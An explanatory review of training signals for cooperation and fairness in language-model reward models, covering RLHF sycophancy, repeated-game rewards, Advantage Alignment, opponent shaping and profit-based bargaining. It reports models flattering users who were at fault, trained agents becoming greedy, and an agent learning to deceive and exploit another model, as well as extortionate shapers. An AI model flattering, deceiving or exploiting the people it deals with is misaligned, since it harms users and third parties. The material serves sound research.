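# Training signals for cooperation and fairness in reward models, beyond human preference labels

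## Reward models, preference labels and the problem of social behaviour

A reward model is a learned model that scores behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind such chatbots, use these scores to train a second model, the policy, which produces the answers. The reward model usually learns from preference labels, each recording which of two outputs an annotator judged better. Together these steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

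RLHF suits qualities that a reader can judge from the text alone, such as clarity or tone. It suits cooperation and fairness less well, because they depend on how several people fare, some of whom never take part in the conversation. Researchers have therefore tried other training signals (information used to determine which behaviour a system learns to produce more often), drawn from sources such as payoffs from games, profits from bargaining, votes and records of how people play. Most of this work keeps much of the RLHF method but changes its inputs.

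### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into a single number. They then fit this number to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts paired comparisons into scores. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the formula gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen one:

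$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the labelled pairs.

Suppose a user writes that he skipped his sister's wedding after a quarrel, and asks whether he was wrong. Answer A reassures him, and answer B suggests that he call her and apologise. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the gap of 1 gives a predicted probability of 73% that an annotator prefers A. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training slightly widens the gap. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training raises B's score and lowers A's, with a gradient nearly three times as large.

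Suppose many annotators label the same pair, and 60% of them prefer the reassuring answer. The score gap that best fits their labels is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. A high score therefore means that annotators tend to prefer an answer to its alternatives, and it does not directly measure whether the answer makes anyone better off.

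Once the reward model exists, training raises the policy's expected score while a penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to this problem:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The starting policy is $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training favours high scores. If the starting policy gives the two wedding answers equally often and the gap is 0.41, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained policy reassures the user 60% of the time, matching the annotators. At $\beta = 5$ it does so 88% of the time, so training has amplified the annotators' mild preference.

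Shapira and colleagues show that training makes a behaviour more frequent exactly when, among the starting policy's own answers, that behaviour correlates with a high value of $e^{\beta r}$. They study sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreement with a user's false belief. In their experiments, gaps in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. The algebra applies to any trait of an answer that annotators happen to like, even when there is no false belief to check, as in a quarrel over a wedding.

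### One side of the story

An annotator who labels the pair in the example reads one party's account without hearing from the sister, judges the advice before anyone has acted on it, and loses nothing if it is bad. These limits matter a good deal when an answer affects a third person, though not much when the task is to pick the clearer explanation of photosynthesis.

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert argues more broadly that labels are an imperfect signal. Preferences depend on framing and context and drift over time, and a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's culture into one number. He also leaves open whether labels from paid annotators carry over to end users. One remedy is to ask the users, as ChatGPT has done by showing people two answers side by side and recording their choice. Users who rate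 answers this way have a stake in them, but when the question is about a quarrel, the rater is one of the parties to it.

Another remedy is to replace the human annotator. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of work in which an LLM supplies the labels, largely because human labels are expensive. But an LLM that reads the same two answers to the same one-sided account has no more information about the sister than a human annotator does.

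The most direct evidence on how people rate one-sided advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They gave the models 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as deception or forgery, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in all 2,000 posts. An LLM judge, a language model that scores text against written criteria, then sorted the models' answers.

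On average, the models endorsed the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful statements. On general advice, they endorsed users' actions 48% more than human respondents did, whose own rate was 39%. These percentages count only answers that took an explicit position. For the harmful statements, the median model gave 1,432 such answers, a little over a fifth of the set, so the 47% does not apply to all the harmful statements. The Reddit figure is more informative because those posts had a human verdict, which the models contradicted about half the time.

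The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read an answer that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. One of these experiments also varied how human the answer sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

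| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dilemma, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who had read a disapproving answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. Yet people trusted the endorsing model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair", although in an exploratory analysis its answers mentioned the other person less often. Neither a machine-like tone nor knowing that an AI had written the answer weakened the effect on people's judgement.

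If ratings like these became training data, a reward model would learn to score endorsement above challenge, and the policy would follow. This is an inference, because each participant rated one answer rather than comparing two, as a preference label requires. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral answers as approval. The repair measure captures intentions, and the letters are the closest evidence of behaviour. Nobody collected ratings from the other party to the quarrel. Newer models have since replaced the eleven tested, so the endorsement rates may soon be out of date, but the ratings should stay relevant for longer because they come from people.

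There is also more direct evidence on labels, though less of it. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied ELEPHANT, their benchmark for flattering advice, to datasets that developers use for preference training and found that these datasets also implicitly reward such advice.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious objection to blaming the labels for all this. It measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small open models whose makers release a copy at every stage. On ELEPHANT, one of three benchmarks, OLMo 3 scored 52.9% after its initial training on raw text, 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning (in which a model imitates example answers), and 87.9% after preference training. For the other two families, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, preference training lowered the score slightly. Over nine combinations of model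 and benchmark, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Two points weaken the objection. First, frontier models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the example answers, so preference labels may have influenced those answers indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Second, they found that the chosen answers in the preference data leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three families.

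The theory of Shapira and colleagues helps to reconcile the findings. It holds that the change in a behaviour scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the starting policy already shows it. If OLMo 3's 83.9% is taken as that frequency, the product is at most 0.14, compared with 0.25 for a policy that shows the behaviour half the time, so the theory predicts a smaller change. On present evidence, preference labels are probably not the source of most of this behaviour in these small models. But preference training also did little to remove it, which is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to teach even-handedness this way.

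### Cooperation and fairness are separate targets

Cooperation here means raising the joint outcome when the parties' incentives conflict. Fairness concerns how outcomes and burdens are divided between the parties, and by what procedure. An assistant that talks a user out of apologising to a sibling may fail at cooperation by leaving both siblings worse off than if they had reconciled, and at fairness by putting all the blame on the absent one.

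The prisoner's dilemma shows how the two can differ. Two players, A and B, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by defecting, getting 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. If both players consider only their own payoffs, they therefore both defect and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 each they get when both cooperate. A situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does, is called a social dilemma.

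Mutual cooperation is the best outcome on almost any view, with a summed payoff of 6, split evenly. The sum is 4 when A defects against a cooperating B and 2 when both defect, so a reward equal to the summed payoff ranks exploiting a cooperating partner above mutual defection. A reward for equality reverses that ranking. A policy could score well on one of these rewards and badly on the other, and a single number labelled "prosocial" would not show which.

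Fairness has several standards. If two people earn 120 dollars together, one working eight hours and the other four, equal shares give each of them 60. Shares in proportion to contribution give 80 and 40 if contribution is measured in hours, though the two may disagree about that measure. A third standard, priority to the worst off, favours the arrangement in which the person with the least gets the most. With a fixed sum, this means equal shares. If a different arrangement of the work would bring in 150 dollars, but only with a split of 85 and 65, the unequal split is better by this standard because the person with less gets 65 instead of 60. Some rules combine fairness with efficiency. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, maximises the product of the two parties' gains.

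These standards apply only to the result. A split of 60 and 60 may come from an agreement, a coin toss or an order, and people who accept the result can still object to how it was reached. One procedural test is to swap the roles. ELEPHANT contains 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts in which the second post retells the first from the other party's point of view, and a model that absolves the narrator both times counts as sycophantic. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This is weak evidence at most, because it comes from a five-week project on a single reasoning model.

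### Three routes from an outcome to a reward

Training on outcomes instead of opinions still requires turning each outcome into a number. The simplest way is to use a computed reward, a score that a fixed rule works out with no learned model in between. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a program reads the moves, looks up the payoff and gives the policy a reward of 3. This removes the annotators' taste altogether, but it requires an outcome that code can read. It also shifts responsibility for bias from the annotators to whoever specifies the reward. For tasks with an automatic checker, Shapira and colleagues attribute a biased reward to a failure of specification, whereas they trace bias in a reward learned from preferences to the people who gave the feedback.

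Many outcomes arrive late or cost too much to produce again and again. A developer can then train a model to predict them. Lambert traces these outcome reward models to work on school mathematics, where a model learns to estimate whether a solution will end in the right answer. With an outcome $o$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a predicted probability $p$, the loss is

$$-\big[\,o \log p + (1-o)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

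If the model gives a negotiation a 70% chance of ending in agreement, the loss is 0.36 if the parties agree and 1.20 if talks collapse. For an outcome on a scale, such as a payoff, squared error can replace this formula. The known weakness of outcome labels is the false positive, which Zhong and colleagues list for mathematics, where a correct answer can rest on faulty reasoning. In a negotiation, the counterpart would be an agreement that one side obtained by lying, which would get the same label as an honest agreement if the label records only "agreement".

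The remaining route keeps the preference format but removes the annotator. A program generates two attempts at the same task, compares their outcomes and marks the better one as chosen. In Lambert's examples, which come from domains with checkable answers, a correct solution ranks above an incorrect one, and an answer that follows an instruction to write in lower case ranks above one that ignores it. The resulting pairs can train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, or they can be used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

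Ranking discards the size of the difference between payoffs, so a summed payoff of 6 against 2 yields the same label as 6 against 5. Someone must also decide what "better" means before the program can rank anything. Suppose one game ended 4 and 0 and another ended 1 and 1. Ranking by summed payoff puts the first higher, while ranking by the lowest payoff puts the second higher. Two reward models trained on these rankings would receive opposite labels for the same pair of games.

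### What to ask of a signal

A training signal can leave out the interests of people affected by the behaviour it rewards. The payoff table above covers only the two players. If they are rival shopkeepers who "cooperate" by keeping prices high, the cell with 3 and 3 records a complete success but omits the customers who pay those prices. The annotator's label similarly leaves out the sister's interests.

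Each training signal depends on assumptions about the incentives of the people who produce it. Using game payoffs as a signal assumes that the players care about points. A vote probably carries more information when the voter will live under the result, but that voter also has a reason to vote strategically. Paid annotators have little reason to lie or to think hard.

A training signal for cooperation also assumes a context, including whether players meet once or many times, whether they know the payoffs or have to guess them, and whether they can talk beforehand. A policy that learns to cooperate under one set of conditions has learned something about those conditions, but how much it has learned beyond them has to be tested.

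All of these questions bear on construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Cheng and colleagues checked the LLM judge in their *Social Sycophancy* benchmark against the majority view of three human annotators and found accuracy above 0.83 on every criterion. This is good evidence that the judge applies the criteria much as people do, but it doesn't show that the criteria pick out the right behaviour. Some quarrels have no guilty party, for instance, and a model that absolves both narrators may be correct.

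The same problem is easier to see in games. A single round in which each player scores 3 looks the same whether the policy chose its move to improve the joint outcome, to avoid retaliation for defecting, or at random.

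## Payoffs from repeated games as the reward

Many rounds against different partners can narrow down why a player cooperates. A player who always cooperates, one who cooperates only with partners who do the same, and one who moves at random will earn different amounts against a partner who always defects. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used these differences to compare three rewards in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained LLM agents by reinforcement learning on three two-player games and then paired them with several kinds of partners, using a program to compute every payoff.

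### The three games

The first game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play ten rounds. The payoffs match the earlier table, except that defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 4. The game probably appears in LLMs' training data, so the researchers left out its name and labelled the moves A and B.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round without talking. Each hat is worth either 1 or 10 points to an agent, and so are each book and each ball. Both agents can see all the values, and they always differ over at least one kind of item. Each agent then claims a number of each. If there are $q$ items of a kind, and the agent claims $p_a$ while its partner claims $p_b$, the agent receives

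$$q_a = \frac{q\,p_a}{\max(q,\; p_a + p_b)}$$

If both agents claim ten items, each gets five, but if one claims ten and the other claims none, the first gets everything. Claiming everything is the best reply in any single round, but over many rounds both agents do better if each takes the items it values more.

Trust-and-Split, the third game, adds private information and conversation. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent holds rock, paper or scissors, never the same hand as its partner. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Neither can see the other's hand, so each agent sends one message before claiming coins, and it can write anything. Both hands and both claims become visible after the round, which exposes any lie.

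The results can be compared with two benchmarks. If both agents are honest and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins, they earn 100 and 0, an average of 50. If both claim all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

### Own payoff and summed payoff

The simplest reward is the agent's own payoff. To train agents on it, Piche and colleagues adapted GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training LLMs. They ran several games with the same random draws, so that the agents held the same hands each time. For each round, they added up the points an agent earned from that round onwards, counting later points slightly less, and subtracted the average for the other games in the group. If the result, called the advantage, is positive, training makes what the agent wrote in that round more likely.

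All the models trained this way, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, became greedy in all three games. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their earnings fell to that level during training. In Split No-Comm, they learned to claim every item, including those worth only 1 point to them. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins.

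The obvious remedy is to reward both agents with the sum of their payoffs, a utilitarian reward. Agents trained this way on Trust-and-Split earned 49.9 points a round with each other, almost the maximum. But against agents trained on their own payoff, they earned only 17.5, while their opponents earned 50.6. A fixed rule of claiming everything with the winning hand and nothing with the losing one would earn 25 against a partner who always claims everything. The trained cooperators earned less than that, perhaps because they sometimes claimed less than everything even with the winning hand.

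The reward explains much of this weakness. Suppose a cooperator has the losing hand and faces a greedy partner. If it claims nothing, the partner takes ten coins and the total is 100. If it retaliates by claiming all ten, they split the coins and the total falls to 55. An agent rewarded with the total therefore loses points, at least in that round, by retaliating, which is the only move that could discourage its partner. The summed-payoff agents also trained only with copies of themselves, so they had little experience of a persistent defector.

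*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) found the same weakness in small neural networks, as well as LLMs, playing a similar negotiation game. Agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other but did not learn to retaliate, and agents trained on their own payoff exploited them.

Summed payoffs can also fail when no agent is trying to exploit another. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, trained agents in a climate simulation where companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. With more than two companies and two investors, agents trained on the summed reward no longer found the policies that maximised total wealth. The researchers suspect that having more agents makes it harder to tell whose action raised the total.

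### Advantage Alignment

The third reward starts from the agent's own payoff and adds a term that involves the partner's. It comes from Advantage Alignment, the method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced for small networks and that Piche and colleagues adapted to LLMs. In round $t$, the agent receives the credit

$$C_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

$A^1$ is the agent's advantage and $A^2$ is its partner's. The sum is over the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with a discount factor $\gamma$ (0.9 or 0.96, depending on the game) that gives recent rounds more weight. $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term, and setting it to zero gives own-payoff training. The effect of the added term depends on two signs.

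| The agent's recent rounds | Action that helps the partner | Action that hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Went well | More likely | Less likely |
| Went badly | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent had an advantage of +1 in each of the last two rounds. The discounted sum is $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$. The agent now makes a concession that lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 0.8. If training used only the agent's own payoff, the credit would be −0.5, and training would discourage the concession. The added term contributes $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1.71 \approx 1.23$, so the credit becomes +0.73 and training encourages it. If the agent's advantage had instead been −1 in each of those rounds, the credit would be −1.73, and training would discourage the concession more strongly than own-payoff training does.

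The formula assumes that the partner learns to maximise its own return by choosing more often the moves that bring it more. The agent can then influence the partner by changing the return on those moves. If an earlier round went well for the agent, helping the partner now raises the return on what the partner did in that round, which encourages it to do the same again. If the round went badly, hurting the partner now lowers that return and discourages a repeat. The agent helps or hurts the partner only to increase its own return.

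In practice, this produces reciprocity. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the small networks that Duque and colleagues trained came close to tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. But the sum in the formula measures only how well the agent did, not who was responsible. Comparing games with the same hands removes the luck of the deal, but an agent that did badly because of its own poor claims still gets a negative sum, and the added term then favours hurting the partner.

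Piche and colleagues found that when $\beta$, the weight on the added term, was too large, agents could increase the term by making their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. They therefore chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed in each game: 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split.

A proof in the original paper shows a further limit: the added term has no effect on two policies that already form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Two agents that always defect form such a pair, so the term does not move them towards cooperation. The agents therefore have to learn to cooperate before they settle into defection.

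In their climate study, Duque and colleagues suggest how it does so. Their agents estimate future returns with a second network, whose estimates lag behind as the policy improves. Early in training, this lag makes most advantages positive, so the added term works much like a summed reward. The effect fades as the estimates catch up. This explanation probably doesn't apply to the LLM version, which has no such network and compares games within a group, making the advantages average zero. The LLMs may instead start cooperating because of tendencies learned in earlier training, though nobody has tested this directly.

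### What the agents earned

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, eight separate times, each with a different random seed. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed payoff | Summed payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 |
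| Summed payoff | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Summed-payoff agents score highest when paired with copies of themselves, but they are also the easiest to exploit. Advantage Alignment agents score about 8 points lower in that setting but lose very little to greedy partners, earning nearly as much against them as greedy agents earn against each other.

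In two of the eight runs, the Advantage Alignment agents became greedy and received about the payoff for mutual greed. Given the overall average of 41.6, if those two runs averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, much closer to the maximum.

The two failed runs, in which the agents were greedy, may also explain why Advantage Alignment agents in the last row earned more than the unconditional cooperators they played with, which Piche and colleagues describe as partial exploitation. If the agents in those two runs exploited the cooperators as much as own-payoff agents do, those runs account for the whole gap, and in the other six the agents earned about 43 points and their partners about 44. A breakdown by run would show whether they did.

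The same calculation for Split No-Comm leaves a gap between the agents and a program that always cooperates. The agents earned 134 on average and the program earned 102.7. Without the two greedy runs, the averages would be about 131 and 114. So even the agents in the successful runs seem to have learned in that game that they can safely take from a partner who never retaliates.

The two simpler games otherwise gave similar results. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a constant cooperator, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. In Split No-Comm, they earned 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum, while two constant defectors earned 82.5 each.

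An alternative that would avoid the training is to describe tit-for-tat in the prompt. An untrained model followed such instructions well in the prisoner's dilemma, but it cooperated less robustly than the trained agents in the other two games. Cooperating in those games requires an agent to work out who values what, and in Trust-and-Split also to judge whether the partner was honest.

Removing parts of the method one at a time showed that the formula depends on the other parts. Without the added term, the agents became greedy in every run. Agents also played half their games against earlier versions of themselves, and without this the average in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, the level reached when both agents are greedy. In Trust-and-Split, the comparison between games with the same hands mattered most, and without it the average fell from 41 to 27.

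The method has also worked on only one family of LLMs. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model's output became malformed. They had not adjusted the settings for the new model, so the failure is stronger evidence that the method is fragile than that Olmo3 can't learn reciprocity.

### Partners that learn to exploit

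The own-payoff agents in the table learned to be greedy by playing each other. Training an agent against one particular partner is a harder test of that partner, because the agent can look for the partner's weaknesses. Piche and colleagues first ran this test on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They froze it, set it to low reasoning effort and trained a Qwen agent, many times smaller, to earn as much as possible from it in Trust-and-Split.

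The Qwen agent did badly at first. After about 50 training steps, it began to exploit the larger model, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which, and the gap in their earnings kept growing. GPT-5 nano proved vulnerable in the same way after about 150 steps, though this result comes from a single run. Both opponents played at low reasoning effort and could not learn from one game to the next, so these results do not show how a model that reasons for longer would fare.

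When the frozen partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner failed to exploit it and ended up cooperating, because cooperation earned it the highest reward. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the agents learned reciprocity. If they had only learned to be agreeable, the learner should have found a way to exploit them, as it did with GPT-OSS-120B. However, the test covers only one kind of learner, and a more inventive one might still exploit them.

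### Shaping a partner for better or worse

Advantage Alignment is an opponent-shaping method, which means it takes into account how an agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns. An agent can use this influence to exploit its partner as well as to cooperate. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) showed both uses with one algorithm, ShapeLLM, in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*.

Two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a very small model, played the prisoner's dilemma against each other with the payoffs from the earlier table. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of all the moves so far, so it could learn how its play affected its partner's updates.

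When both copies were ordinary learners, they ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point a round each. The shaper earned 3.96, close to the maximum of 4, while its partner earned 0.10, although the partner could have secured at least 1 by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In Chicken, where two players head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, the shaper earned 2.98 and its partner 1.01.

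The same algorithm helped both players in the Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag together gives the highest payoff but hunting a hare alone is safer. Ordinary pairs mostly hunted hares and earned 1.30 each. With a shaper, both earned 3.96. The shaper had no reason to exploit its partner in this game, because its own best outcome was also the best joint outcome.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to change the reward to get cooperation. They raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's unchanged. The shaper then earned 5.88 and its partner 2.86, both close to the full cooperative payoff. When they used the sum of both players' payoffs as the reward instead, the shaper cooperated while its partner defected. As in Trust-and-Split, retaliating against a defector would have lowered the total.

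These agents chose between two moves with a single token and could not talk. Longer messages might make shaping easier or harder, and larger models might resist it better. But the experiments show that a method's ability to influence a partner is a poor predictor of what it will use that influence for.

Whether a selfish shaper cooperates also depends on its partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that agents that take their partners' learning into account extort ordinary learners, but that extortion turns into cooperation when two such agents meet. Groups made up entirely of these agents stayed in mutual defection, while groups that also included ordinary learners reached cooperation. The ordinary learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to move away from constant defection, and extortion then became unprofitable when those agents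 met each other.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced a similar result without a special shaping method. They trained each small sequence model on its own payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Half the games were against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. The models were not told which kind of partner they faced, so they learned to work it out from the moves and adapt within a game.

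That ability to adapt made them vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two extortionate agents trained against each other then pushed each other towards cooperation. Agents trained with the full mixture of partners learned to cooperate directly, but they defected if the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told each agent whom it was playing.

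This qualifies the finding that own-payoff training makes agents greedy. Piche and colleagues' greedy agents trained in self-play, and the mix of partners may matter as much as the reward. However, all runs that included earlier versions of the same agent but not the added term still turned greedy. Random strategies vary much more than past copies of one model, and nobody has yet tried Weis and colleagues' mixture on LLMs.

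### Fairness in the payoffs

In these games, points measure cooperation reasonably well because the highest possible total is known. They measure fairness much less well. In Trust-and-Split, the round with the highest total gives one agent 100 points and the other nothing, which seems fair only because both agents expect to get the winning hand equally often.

Suppose instead that one agent had the winning hand in eight rounds out of ten. Giving all the coins to whoever values them more would earn that agent 80 points a round and its partner 20. Splitting the coins equally in every round would earn them 41 and 14. The first arrangement is better for both agents, but it leaves a gap of 60 points instead of 27. Rewarding the summed payoff would favor the first arrangement regardless of the gap. In Piche and colleagues' games, the deals are balanced, so agents never have to choose between a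 higher total and a smaller gap.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that research on cooperation often avoids this difficulty by using games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have only one obvious way to cooperate. They propose a game in which two players get nothing unless they pick the same option. One option pays 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and the second pays 2 to each. The first has the higher total, the second is better for the worse-off player, and tossing a coin between them gives the highest product of expected payoffs. Each choice follows a reasonable principle, and agents trained separately on different principles can fail to agree and get nothing.

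Training can make outcomes more equal without rewarding equality. In the climate simulation, Advantage Alignment spread investment across companies more evenly than own-payoff training did, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. This result covers only how investors distributed their money, not how people outside the market fared.

Reciprocity is fair in one respect, since an agent treats its partner as its partner has treated it. But it protects only partners who can retaliate. The agents in Split No-Comm took more from a partner who never retaliated, and their reward did not penalize this. The absent sister in the earlier example could not retaliate either.

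### What the training takes for granted

All three rewards require payoffs that a program can compute. Advantage Alignment also needs the partner's rewards during training, because its formula includes $A^2$. This is easy when one developer trains both agents in a simulated game, but much harder when the partner belongs to another company or is a person whose gains nobody records. After training, the agent plays using only what it can observe. Weis and colleagues' agents never used a partner's rewards, so other methods of learning reciprocity may not need them either.

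The term that Advantage Alignment adds to own-payoff training uses the sum of advantages from earlier rounds, so it is zero in the first round. In a one-round game, the two methods are therefore identical and lead to greed. In a longer game, an agent learns to cooperate in the first round only because its advantage there includes the points it earns later.

Reciprocity also depends on finding out what the partner did. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round, so players can easily punish a lie in the next one. A buyer who haggles once with a stranger and never learns what the goods were worth to the seller can't check for a lie or punish it in a later round.

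## Profit from price bargaining as the reward

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained language models for one-off haggling over price, with each agent's own profit as its reward. The trained agents got better prices, but an LLM judge rated them less honest.

### A price between two limits

In the researchers' example, a buyer and a seller bargain over a kilogram of rice. The buyer can buy the rice elsewhere for $2.00, and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00. Economists call these limits reservation prices. At any price between them, both sides do better than by trading elsewhere. The $1.00 gap is the surplus, and the price determines how they divide it.

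With a price $p$, a buyer's limit $v_B$ and a seller's limit $v_S$, the product that the Nash bargaining solution maximises is

$$(v_B - p)(p - v_S)$$

The product is largest halfway between the limits, here at 1.50 dollars. The mathematician John Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The outcome must leave no possible gain unused, treat parties in identical positions alike, stay the same if one party measures its gains in different units, and stay the same if someone removes options the parties would not have chosen. The rule also has a strategic justification. As *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) describes, rational bargainers who take turns making offers come closer to this outcome the less they mind waiting.

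| Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The buyer's and seller's profits add up to 1.00 at every price, so a reward equal to their sum differs between a deal and no deal but is the same however the profit is split. A reward equal to their product is lower when the split is unfair, falling from 0.25 at a price of 1.50 dollars to 0.16 at 1.80.

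The sum of both sides' profits is more informative when a contract has several terms, because bargaining over a single price only moves money from one side to the other. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses contracts with 7 to 10 terms, where both sides can gain if each gives way on the terms that matter less to it.

One weakness of the Nash solution as a standard of fairness is that it takes the limits as given. If the buyer has no other shop nearby and would pay up to 3.00 dollars, the solution rises to 2.00 dollars, and she pays 50 cents more for the same rice because her alternatives are worse. Anyone who thinks a fair price should not depend on how badly the buyer needs the goods will want a different rule.

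### Bargaining before any training

In each round of the experiments, both agents submitted an offer and a written message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If they reached no deal within six rounds, both got nothing.

The experiment used ten cheap groceries, with new price limits for the buyer and seller in every trial. For rice, the seller's minimum fell between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars and the buyer's maximum between 2.10 and 3.00. The seller's minimum never exceeded the buyer's maximum, so a deal was always possible, and a price of 2.10 for rice would have been within both limits every time.

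In the four information conditions, both agents knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other's limit still knew the range it came from.

GPT-5.2 scored the honesty of each conversation from 0 to 4, with access to the true limits. An agent scores 0 for lying outright about its limit, 1 for making a misleading claim, 2 for keeping quiet without misleading, 3 for being open about its limit while still pursuing its own interest, and 4 for helping the other side at its own expense.

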